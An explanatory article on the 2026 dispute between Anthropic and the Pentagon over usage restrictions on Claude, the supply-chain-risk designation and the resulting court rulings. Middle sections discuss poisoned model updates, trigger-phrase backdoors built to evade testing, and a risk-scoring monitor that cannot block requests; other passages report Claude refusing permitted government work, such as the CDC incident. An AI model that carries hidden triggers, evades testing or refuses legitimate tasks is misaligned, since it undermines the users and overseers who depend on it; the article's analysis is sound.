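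Both sides may be describing the same offer. Anthropic's negotiators probably thought they were being flexible, since a ban with no exceptions would have been stricter. An officer with a missile minutes away would see a city's defense depending on whether an executive answers the phone. The offer was poorly suited to emergencies, and exempting missile defense in advance could have avoided the problem. The two sides may have come close to agreeing on this, since Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic was amenable on a case in which software has to pick a weapon according to a trajectory.

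But he would not accept a general exemption for defensive systems. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes an email from the court record in which he told Amodei that the Pentagon does not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons. His objection was reasonable, because the same radar, software and interceptor can protect a city or an invading fleet.

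### Emails and drafts

After weeks without a reply in the new year, Michael wrote that he hoped to engage with Amodei's "revised POV". Amodei's view had changed little, and on January 15 he sent a detailed explanation of the two limits. He stressed that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of "how these particular models behave", including their failure modes, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles".

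Both men were also unhappy with the press coverage. Amodei had published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on February 12. Unnamed officials were briefing reporters about the talks. Michael came to think the coverage, which portrayed the Pentagon as pursuing killer robots and domestic spying, was "an info op". Amodei complained to Michael about statements by "senior administration officials".

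On February 15, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was considering ending its relationship with Anthropic and was pressing four leading AI companies to accept the same "all lawful purposes" terms for weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations. Late that evening, Amodei wrote to Michael that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language". Internal Tech Emails published the opening of the message in *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026).

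Later drafts did not resolve the disagreement. Near the end, Amodei told Michael that the Pentagon's latest language seemed to "completely remove our redlines". In an interview just after the deadline, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that further drafts had not conceded the two limits in any meaningful way, and noted that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had publicly restated the all-lawful-use position the day before. Michael evidently thought the two sides were closer. On March 4, after the deadline had passed, he replied to another draft with "I think we are very close here".

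### The question about an operation

Michael told Pirate Wires that the real "trigger point" was the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. US forces carried out the raid, which included airstrikes, with the help of Palantir software that uses Claude. Later, a senior Anthropic executive asked someone at Palantir how Claude had been used. Michael said Anthropic was "trying to get classified information."

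Nobody has published the executive's words, and accounts of the episode differ. Michael's March 2 memorandum justifying the designation says the question came "during a time of active military operations", but in the interview he described a call made after the raid. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's ruling in the second lawsuit, refers to a dispute over whether Anthropic's prohibitions barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation, and states that this left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. The California court noted that the record before it did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, law or morality, or something else. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the use. Before the Pentagon acted against the company, Amodei confirmed to officials that Anthropic did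 not object to the use.

In the same March memorandum, Michael wrote that the terms of service in the prime contractor's agreement "clearly permitted" the use. If so, the two restrictions did not apply to the operation, and the complaint is about a supplier asking questions. That is still a real complaint, because a commander who learns that a software company wants details of last month's raid may wonder what the company will do if it dislikes the answer.

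Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model, so the company that ran the platform was the obvious one to ask. But an executive's informal inquiry was a poor substitute for an agreed way to check whether the Pentagon was observing the restrictions.

According to the undisputed facts in the California case, the Pentagon made its "all lawful purposes" request in the fall of 2025, months before the raid. The incident therefore cannot explain the original demand, and at most it made the Pentagon more insistent. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, drawing on press reports, instead presents the request as a result of the inquiry.

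### The February 24 meeting and the refusal

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, in Washington on February 24. PBS News reported that an anonymous source described the meeting's tone as cordial. According to Heck, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He said nothing about the models being unsafe or compromised.

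He ended by giving Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic answered the Pentagon's demand a day early. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience accede". He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose another supplier. If the Pentagon switched, Anthropic would help with the handover and keep its models available for as long as necessary, on the broad terms it had already proposed.

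Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and one of Amodei's main rivals, sided with Anthropic on the day of the deadline. According to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026), Altman suggested that most of the field shares the same red lines, and lawmakers from both parties questioned the Pentagon's approach.

### Whether a written restriction is a veto

The Pentagon's argument is about accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws that bind the armed forces, and officers who break those laws answer to courts and commanders. Anthropic's executives answer to none of these people for how a war is fought. Michael put it more bluntly, saying that a company can't sell AI to the Department of War and then not let it do "Department of War things" (Fortune, 2026).

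If every developer set its own limits, a headquarters using models from four companies would have to follow four sets of company rules, and planners would need to know which model they could use for which task. Gioino (2026) reports the government's view that company limits create so many gray areas that the technology becomes useless. A supplier's influence also grows as the customer comes to depend on it. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeals court, argued after the California ruling that a company cannot expect the benefits of being embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

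The two restrictions did not give Anthropic a veto in the usual sense of a power to stop a particular decision once somebody has proposed it. The parties knew the restrictions before any operation began, so a commander could plan within them. Anthropic could not tighten them during an operation if it disliked the target. The California court also recorded as undisputed that Anthropic could not block a breach of the restrictions on a military network.

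Even so, a restriction can work like a veto when its meaning is unclear and the supplier decides how to interpret it. Suppose Claude ranks 80 targets in an hour and one officer approves them all after a few seconds' thought on each. Amodei's public definition of a fully autonomous weapon seems not to apply, because a human is in the loop, but one could easily argue that the officer's role was nominal. A lawyer advising the commander might want Anthropic's opinion before the operation goes ahead. The company would then have real influence over the operation, even if it had not sought any.

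The December 4 proposal made this worse because it turned a fixed rule into one that the supplier could relax on request. A safer contract would have defined the borderline cases and let the Pentagon's interpretation stand during an operation, leaving any dispute about breach until afterward. Anthropic would have lost little, because it could not enforce its own interpretation in real time.

The veto charge has more force against the refusals trained into Claude. The D.C. Circuit's majority stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself, and that these had stopped tasks for government users more than once. In one case from the California record, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, in 2025, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. A similar refusal during a battle could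 do more damage than any contract clause, although nobody at Anthropic would be making a decision at the time. The any-lawful-use clause would not prevent such refusals, because it changes only what the Pentagon is entitled to do with a model. The model behaves the same way until the developer or someone else retrains it.

On the known facts, the two restrictions limited what Anthropic sold, and calling them a "veto" overstates them. The Pentagon could reasonably refuse to buy on those terms. Its objection to private companies setting their own usage rules would hold even if Anthropic's rules were perfectly clear.

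### Whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons

Anthropic objects to fully autonomous weapons mainly because of its technology's current limits. Amodei wrote that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that without proper oversight such weapons can't exercise the judgment of trained troops. He did not rule them out permanently, and said they may one day be critical to national defense. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make them more reliable, but Amodei says the Pentagon did not accept.

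Legality doesn't answer this objection, since a lawful weapon can still hit the wrong building. It is harder to settle who should judge whether the model is reliable enough. Anthropic knows how the model was trained and where it tends to fail, while the Pentagon knows the mission and can run trials with real sensors and weapons. The Pentagon also has to weigh Claude's errors against those of tired soldiers or the consequences of doing nothing, and it accepts more risk on principle, as Hegseth's line about imperfect alignment shows. A developer has good reason to insist on a warning, and perhaps on a test before use. Its case for an outright ban depends on the current state of the technology and weakens as models become more reliable.

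### Whether "lawful" settles the surveillance question

The surveillance argument gets stronger as models improve. Under current law, Amodei wrote, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Intelligence agencies have acknowledged that the practice raises privacy concerns, and members of both parties in Congress oppose it. The labor involved has partly limited it so far. An agency might own location records for millions of phones. Analysts would need days to combine them with other purchased data and work out where one person sleeps, worships and meets friends, but a language model can do this for everyone in the records.

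Each purchase and query in this example may be legal, in which case an any-lawful-use clause would permit the whole program. Amodei made this point directly to Michael. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, so an ordinary inquiry could become broader without anyone deciding that it should.

Pentagon officials told the press that the two uses are already not permitted, because humans stay in the loop for lethal decisions and the military does not conduct domestic surveillance, as Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities* reported. If that is right, writing the limits into the contract would have constrained the Pentagon little in practice, and officials may have feared the precedent more than the limits. But their assurance also depends on what counts as surveillance. An official who uses the word only for intercepting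 calls or following suspects can truthfully deny that the military does it while another office analyzes purchased data. And where a prohibition comes from the Pentagon's own policy, the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress or its suppliers.

The best argument against Anthropic's position is that closing gaps in the law is Congress's job. On autonomous weapons, the company could claim special knowledge of its own product. But its view that mass surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values" is a political judgment, however widely shared, and a defense contractor has no special standing to make it for the country. A contract also protects privacy poorly, because it binds one supplier and the agency can go to another.

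The wording of the surveillance restriction is also unclear. Amodei sometimes refers to "domestic" surveillance, which suggests a place, and sometimes to surveillance of Americans, who may be anywhere. A counterintelligence team looking for a foreign spy near a naval base might search the purchased phone locations of 200,000 people, nearly all of them American. This search could count as counterintelligence, which Anthropic supports, or mass surveillance, which it prohibits.

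These are reasons to draft the limit carefully and to want a statute as well, but they don't show that the word "lawful" is a sufficient limit. Under the clause, the government takes responsibility for staying within the law, but a developer can't tell from it whether the government will compile files on Americans from data it has bought. OpenAI, which signed with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline, found its own terms insufficient on this point. Within days it renegotiated them to add restrictions on how intelligence agencies may use its models, according to Fortune (2026).

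## Whether Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude on military networks

To justify excluding Anthropic as a supplier, the Pentagon cited what Anthropic might do to Claude once the military depended on it, although the contract talks had concerned how the Pentagon could use Claude. Emil Michael, who had led the talks, made this case in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, 2026. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the memorandum is the only analysis supporting the supply-chain-risk designation that the court reviewed.

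### The memorandum's technical claims

Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude, or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", if it felt the military had crossed its red lines. He also warned of hidden biases and of backdoors, concealed features that let an outsider enter or alter a system. He described "drift", in which Claude would "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. On this view, the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

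To shut Claude down during an operation, Anthropic would need a working connection to the machines or some other way to send them a command. Drift, as Michael described it, would require Anthropic to keep feeding data into a model already in use. A backdoor requires neither, because a developer could build it in before delivery and need no access to the model afterward.

Michael did not explain how Anthropic would do any of this, and the court found no explanation elsewhere in the Pentagon's record. The record included a vendor's due diligence report from February 26, but the court found no evidence of these risks in it.

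The concern that Anthropic could shut Claude down applies to the ordinary service, where the company can close a customer's account in minutes, but not to a copy inside a classified network. The court concluded that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding" of the technology.

### The evidence on access

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said in a declaration to the California court that Anthropic has no role in deployment after it gives the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. He said the company cannot access, alter or shut down the deployed copy, or see the prompts that military users type. By his account, the model does not change or degrade on its own, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To change Claude's behavior, the company has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one.

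These facts refute the shutdown claim and rule out drift in Michael's sense. A static model can still become less useful as the world changes. If an adversary fields a new drone after Claude's training ends, Claude won't recognize the drone's name unless a user supplies the information. But that problem comes from a lack of new data, and the usual fix is a newer model from the same developer.

Because Anthropic had an interest in this account, the government's response matters. The Pentagon and its contractors run the machines and could have shown the court a connection to Anthropic if one existed. The Pentagon had also begun auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the government never claimed that the audit had found any wrongdoing. The government offered no evidence against Ramasamy's description of access and even relied on his account of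 the testing process in its own argument. Anthropic repeated the point to the appeals court in April, saying it has no "kill switch" after deployment, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported.

### Claude Gov's safeguards

Commercial Claude has safeguards, separate from the model, that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov instead has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block a request or affect the model's answer. Anthropic has no access to the scores.

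An analyst might give Claude Gov a year of Americans' phone locations and ask where each person sleeps. Claude might decline because of its training. If it complies, the monitor may record a high score, but the analyst still gets the addresses and Anthropic does not find out. The only remaining restriction is the usage policy's ban on mass surveillance of Americans, which the California court called "a purely contractual limit".

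The monitor's scores might have helped both sides by showing an inspector inside the Pentagon where to start looking for misuse, without sending any prompts to Anthropic. In its findings, the court does not mention anyone at the Pentagon reviewing the scores for that purpose.

### From a shutdown to a poisoned update

The government's account of the danger changed within weeks of the lawsuit. On March 17, Michael told the California court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the military's use of Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would deliver a new version it had "poisoned", or secretly trained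 to fail or misbehave.

At a hearing on July 30, James Harlow of the Justice Department explained why the government thought AI deserved special treatment. Parloff (2026), who followed the hearing live, paraphrased the exchange in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. Harlow said that a buyer can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specification, but can't do the same with a large AI model. He said the developer knows far more about the model than the buyer does and could add an undisclosed guardrail with each new version. Judge Rita Lin asked whether a shipment of drones could also contain software that makes them self-destruct. Harlow replied that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate in the same way.

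Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, called the change of argument evidence of pretext. He said the memorandum's main concern had been control after deployment, and the government turned to what happens before deployment only once Anthropic had shown that it had no such control. Lin largely agreed. But while the government had abandoned its main claim for one about updates that was harder to disprove, the new claim was not wholly new. The memorandum had also raised, as a secondary concern, an "unapproved, vendor-side modification" that might introduce hard-to-detect vulnerabilities.

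In its revised argument, the government wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin pointed out that, if so, Anthropic could not have removed the risk by accepting the any-lawful-use clause on February 27. Mongan had made a related point at the hearing, arguing that a real saboteur would have promised the Pentagon anything it wanted and then carried out the sabotage, rather than pick a public fight over two usage restrictions.

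### What testing can and cannot catch

Under the process Ramasamy described, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it for operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its behavior with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations, though it responds to feedback and requests.

How well this works depends on what "poisoned" means. The government used the word for deliberate sabotage, such as a model that gives false coordinates in wartime. Much of what Harlow described was milder, a new guardrail that Anthropic hadn't disclosed. An undisclosed guardrail is far more plausible than sabotage, because Anthropic routinely trains guardrails into its models. Testers can also catch one much more easily, for example by asking a new version to help with targeting and seeing whether it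 refuses.

Rare failures are harder to find. If a new version wrongly refused one targeting request in every 1,000, a set of 5,000 varied and realistic test requests would miss the problem less than 1 percent of the time. If it failed on one request in a million, the same tests would miss it more than 99 percent of the time. A saboteur would try to make the failure rare. Developers can train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase or date appears in its input, and ordinary test prompts won't expose the behavior unless one contains the trigger. Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings, but they can't yet rule out a well-hidden trigger that way.

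Harlow was therefore right that the Pentagon cannot inspect Claude as it would a rifle, and Lin's ruling doesn't contradict him. She found that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a vulnerability introduced by Anthropic. That was enough to decide the case, but it leaves open whether those tests would catch a flaw that a skilled developer had designed to evade them. The security certifications Claude received in 2025 don't settle this either, because they concern the cloud systems around the model more than its behavior.

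Sabotage by a hidden trigger would also be difficult for Anthropic. Because it could not send instructions to the deployed copy, it would have to predict which situation it would want to disrupt and what words or data would appear in it. The trigger might show up in testing if it was too common, or never fire if it was too rare. Anthropic would be risking its whole business, and the California court found no articulable reason to think that it planned such an attempt.

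The Pentagon decides when a new model goes into service, and this control protects it better than testing alone. It can keep the current version running while it tries the new one on low-stakes work and compares the two for months. Because the old model is static, a version that has behaved well on a certain kind of task will not suddenly acquire new restrictions. The comparison delays deployment, however, and Hegseth's 30-day target for putting new models into use leaves little time for it. A military that fears poisoned updates has good reason to relax that target, at least for models that support lethal operations.

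### The appeals court and trained-in refusals

The D.C. Circuit, which ruled for the Pentagon in September under a different statute, emphasized restrictions that Anthropic openly builds into Claude. Because Anthropic trains these refusals into the model, Claude could still refuse requests on military networks even if Anthropic had no connection to the military's machines and had planted no hidden trigger.

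The majority described narrow and broad restrictions on Claude. Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains the model on a constitution, a document of general principles for how Claude should behave. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the court that these principles include weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting values such as privacy and political freedom. The court also quoted Amodei's view that such training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality".

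A military customer has more reason to worry about broad principles than about narrow prohibitions. Testers can easily check whether Claude will provide a recipe for nerve gas. They will have a much harder time predicting how a model trained to respect privacy will handle a lawful request to trace a suspected spy through his relatives' messages. The model might comply fully, leave out the relatives, or refuse. Anthropic may never have considered the case, and the model's response could change with the wording of the request.

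The majority relied on Claude's past refusals of government tasks and on the dispute over the overseas operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

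Past refusals show that Anthropic's training can get in the way of government work, but not that Anthropic would deliberately add a new obstacle to work that its contract permits. Katsas was reviewing whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, which is easier to establish than whether it was correct.

### The CDC incident

The best publicly documented refusal is one that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency, encountered in 2025 while using commercial Claude. According to Ramasamy, once Anthropic knew of the problem, it promptly made Claude usable in a way that suited the CDC's mission and expertise. The California court found no indication that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even carelessly, or that the CDC was unhappy with the outcome.

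The court did not say what the CDC had asked. The CDC studies dangerous germs, so its prompts could easily have triggered safeguards against biological weapons, but this is a guess. It is also unclear which safeguard was responsible. Commercial Claude has safeguards outside the model, and these can intervene, while Claude Gov's monitor cannot. If one of those outside safeguards blocked the CDC's prompts, the Pentagon can learn little from the incident about the model it was using. It can learn more if the refusals came from Claude's training, though Anthropic had trained Claude Gov specifically to refuse less.

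At the hearing, Lin reminded Harlow that the CDC had used the commercial model. Harlow answered that a guardrail had still prevented a permitted use, and that the Pentagon feared the same thing happening when lives were at stake. In Parloff's account, Harlow treated the episode as showing how the risk could arise in practice. The episode does show that a developer can block legitimate work unintentionally, but it is very weak evidence of likely sabotage, since Anthropic helped remove the obstacle.

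How a refusal gets fixed is at least as relevant to the military as the refusal itself. In an email during the contract talks, Anthropic described the CDC's problem as "now almost resolved", so the fix took some time even though the CDC was a civilian agency using a commercial product. On a classified network, Anthropic could not see the failed prompt or change the deployed model. The prime contractor might be able to adjust its own instructions to Claude, and an officer could reword the request. If neither worked, the unit would have to switch to another model or wait for Anthropic to train a new version and for the Pentagon to test it. The same lack of access that prevents Anthropic from shutting Claude down also makes an accidental refusal harder to fix.

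### Influence without a switch

Anthropic's influence over a deployed model comes almost entirely from decisions it made before delivery. Its staff chose the training data, wrote the principles and decided which answers to reward. Those choices affect whether Claude refuses a request, and also what it says when it answers. For example, when estimating civilian casualties from a strike, one model might routinely give higher figures or more warnings than another because of how its developer trained it. A commander who relies on the estimate therefore relies partly on the developer's judgment.

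This is a real form of power, but it differs from the one in Michael's memorandum because a developer cannot use it to respond to events. It does not let the developer stop a particular raid, punish the Pentagon for a news story or act on a change of mind about a target. The same tendencies also affect every user of that version, so an attempt to obstruct one kind of operation could disrupt much harmless work. The Pentagon can discover many of these tendencies in advance and plan around them.

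Harlow told Lin that the Pentagon had never asked Anthropic for a special model and only wanted to use the product without the company's external limits. If that is right, the Pentagon was asking to change the contract, whereas the refusals that later persuaded the appeals court came from the model.

Other terms would have dealt with trained-in refusals more directly. Anthropic could have listed the restrictions it had knowingly trained into each version, given notice of any changes, and promised to help when Claude refused a permitted task. The list would not cover every refusal, because developers don't know everything their models will decline to do. But testers would know where to look, and the Pentagon could hold any omission against the company.

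### Whether other suppliers pose the same risk

Most of the technical argument applies to any advanced AI model. Such models are too large and complex for a buyer to understand fully by inspection, and their developers know more about how they were trained than customers do. The California court noted that the government had conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than other "black box" models. The court added that many sellers of ordinary defense software could also try to hide unwanted functions in an update.

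The government said the difference was trust. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, an executive had asked about Claude's use in an operation, and the company had argued its case in the press. Harlow said the executive's question might reveal a "corporate moral judgment" that Anthropic would build into a later model. At the appeals court's hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier could together be sufficient grounds, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

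This argument has some merit. A buyer that cannot fully check a product has to rely on the seller's intentions, and a company that considers some military uses wrong is more likely than an indifferent one to train its model against them. Anthropic also puts unusual emphasis on giving Claude values of its own. The Pentagon could reasonably expect more friction from Anthropic's models without believing that the company was an enemy.

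But a developer's public objections are weak evidence of hidden sabotage. The Pentagon can use them to decide which tasks to test most carefully, whereas a supplier with a concealed grievance, or a foreign agent on its staff, would give no such warning. Signing an any-lawful-use clause doesn't make a developer's model easier to inspect. Other developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a company that has accepted every term the Pentagon wants can still deliver a model that refuses a lawful order because of a mistake in training. The Pentagon would need to run the same tests on that company's models as on Claude.

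## The supply-chain-risk designation and the two court rulings

Anthropic refused the any-lawful-use clause on February 26, 2026, and by March 4 the Pentagon had formally excluded the company as a supplier. The Pentagon relied on two similarly worded statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each in a different court. In August a judge in California threw out one designation, ruling that it was retaliation for speech. In September a divided D.C. Circuit upheld the other because it read the newer statute as covering suppliers that mean no harm.

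### Two posts and two letters

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the Pentagon's deadline had passed, President Trump used a Truth Social post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies that already relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. Trump wrote that Anthropic would face "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

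Read literally, Hegseth's ban covered business that had nothing to do with the military. A company that made tents for the army and used Claude to answer customers' emails would have had to give up either the army's business or Claude.

The legal documents came afterward. Michael's memorandum is dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The next day Anthropic received two letters, one under Section 3252 and one under Section 4713, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The government did not show Anthropic the determination until after the company sued.

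The letters were much narrower than the posts. Section 3252 allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic, as a contractor or subcontractor, from purchases involving national-security systems. Section 4713 can apply across the government, but the Pentagon invoked it only for its own contracts, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted. Both statutes concern work on federal contracts, so neither gave the Pentagon a clear basis for restricting how contractors use Anthropic's products in their other work.

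### Two definitions and two courts

Section 3252 originated in a 2010 Senate report, which warned that a globalized technology industry had left the Pentagon's systems open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Congress passed Section 4713 in 2018 as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and its wording differs from Section 3252's in several important ways.

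| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
| With what result | surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise degrade" a national-security system | surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise manipulate" information technology or the data on it |
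| Notice | to committees of Congress | to the supplier, with a chance to respond, before the decision unless the matter is urgent |
| Where Anthropic sued | federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |

Both require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available.

"Adversary" and "subvert" both imply hostility, so to use Section 3252 the government has to connect the supplier to someone who wants to undermine the government's systems. "Any person" removes that requirement. "Manipulate" can mean tampering by deceit, as with a manipulated election, or handling something skillfully, as a pilot manipulates the controls. If Congress meant tampering, a supplier that states its restrictions openly is probably outside the definition, but if it meant skillful handling, almost any developer that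 shapes its model's behavior could be inside it.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because the two statutes have different rules for judicial review. Only the D.C. Circuit can review actions under Section 4713, and petitions must be filed within 60 days. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic could challenge the action under that section in an ordinary trial court, along with its complaints about the two posts.

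### The California ruling

On March 26, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking Trump's order, Hegseth's directive and the Section 3252 designation. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim without a trial, because the material facts were undisputed.

Lin's main holding concerned the First Amendment. The government argued that statements connected to a contract negotiation are not protected speech. Lin disagreed, citing Supreme Court decisions recognizing that contract talks can raise matters of great public concern. She then looked for the motive in what officials had written. Hegseth had accused the company of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memorandum, Michael complained that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" and listed the company's conduct in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen. The Pentagon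 had also announced the penalty on social media before it began the formal process, which Lin thought made little sense except as a way to make a public example of a critic.

Under binding precedent, the government then had to prove that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin found that it had not proved this. The two restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling the company untrustworthy, and nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. The government also pointed to a leaked message in which Amodei told employees that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying was "just straight up lies", but the article that published it was dated March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determination.

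Courts usually give the government more latitude over the speech of its own contractors than over the public's. Lin held that this rule did not apply because the Pentagon had gone beyond ending or refusing a contract and used the government's sovereign power. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the test more lenient to the government.

She also found that the government had violated due process by imposing the measures without first giving Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, and that it had shown no urgency that justified skipping that step. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about dealing with it. The company feared losing 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients if the full restrictions stood.

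Lin's remaining holdings rested on Section 3252 and on administrative law. She held that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk and that the statute gave Hegseth no power to order what she called a secondary boycott. The Pentagon conceded that it had made procedural errors, which Lin found were not harmless. She also found its reasons inadequate. Hegseth asserted in his letter that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but the Pentagon's record listed no alternatives it had considered. One obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude and accept Anthropic's offer to help with the handover.

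The ruling left the Pentagon free to pick another AI vendor, a right Lin described as undisputed. Her March injunction had expressly allowed it to move to other providers by lawful means. Anthropic lost one significant claim, that Trump had exceeded his powers as president.

### The April order

The California injunction did not affect the designation under Section 4713. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation during the case, and the court refused on April 8. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the D.C. Circuit case summary. They agreed to hear the case quickly and held argument on May 19.

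Anthropic won in California but remained excluded from Pentagon contracts. In July, Mayer Brown told contractors that the Section 4713 designation was in effect and that agencies were directing them to comply. The government appealed the March injunction without seeking an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### The D.C. Circuit majority

On September 25, Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, upheld the exclusion. He relied on dictionary definitions of the key words in Section 4713, under which "manipulate" means to skillfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" means to decline to grant or allow. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Katsas as accepting that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but holding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

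On this reading, training Claude to decline a task counts as controlling the model's operation to deny a function. The lack of a remote shutoff did not help the company's case, because the Pentagon would need new versions and could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". Katsas also thought the Pentagon was due more deference on national security assessments than on ordinary purchasing decisions.

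The majority accepted Hegseth's finding that no milder measure would be enough. It reasoned that a narrower measure would have required examining every prime contractor's use of Claude, with the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" that this involved, and that Hegseth could prefer a clean break. The problem was real, since contractors had built Claude into their products to varying degrees, and ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed it from theirs. But the statutory test is whether a milder measure is reasonably available, and few exclusions will fail that test if avoiding inconvenience is enough to satisfy it.

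Anthropic had also complained that the Pentagon claimed urgency to skip the advance notice that Section 4713 normally requires. The majority held that any error was harmless because Anthropic later made its case and lost, so an earlier hearing would not have helped it. The Pentagon had sent a further notice with its supporting documents on March 19, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on June 3. The majority rejected the due-process claim on similar grounds, holding that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic afterward.

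This part of the ruling is weak. Hegseth had said publicly on February 27 that "this decision is final", and an official who has said that is less open to persuasion in May than he would have been in February. The majority's approach also gives an agency little reason to provide notice beforehand, since it can hold the hearing later, reject the supplier's arguments and then cite the rejection as proof that the delay did no harm. The urgency was also doubtful because the Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, although it might still have had reason to stop contractors from adding more of it in the meantime.

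### The two courts on speech

The majority agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion did the company serious harm, but disagreed with her about what caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage on causation, which relies on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had responded by awarding it a contract. Amodei published his essay on AI abuses in January, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic rejected the clause. Katsas read Hegseth's post as a complaint about that rejection in "pungent" language, while Lin had read it as evidence of retaliation.

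Part of the disagreement comes from the legal tests. Lin needed to find only that speech was a substantial motive, and the burden then shifted to the government. Katsas saw no causal link, so he had no mixed motives to weigh. The two judges also reviewed different measures. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from Pentagon contracts, whereas Lin also reviewed a government-wide ban and an order that every defense contractor stop doing business with the company.

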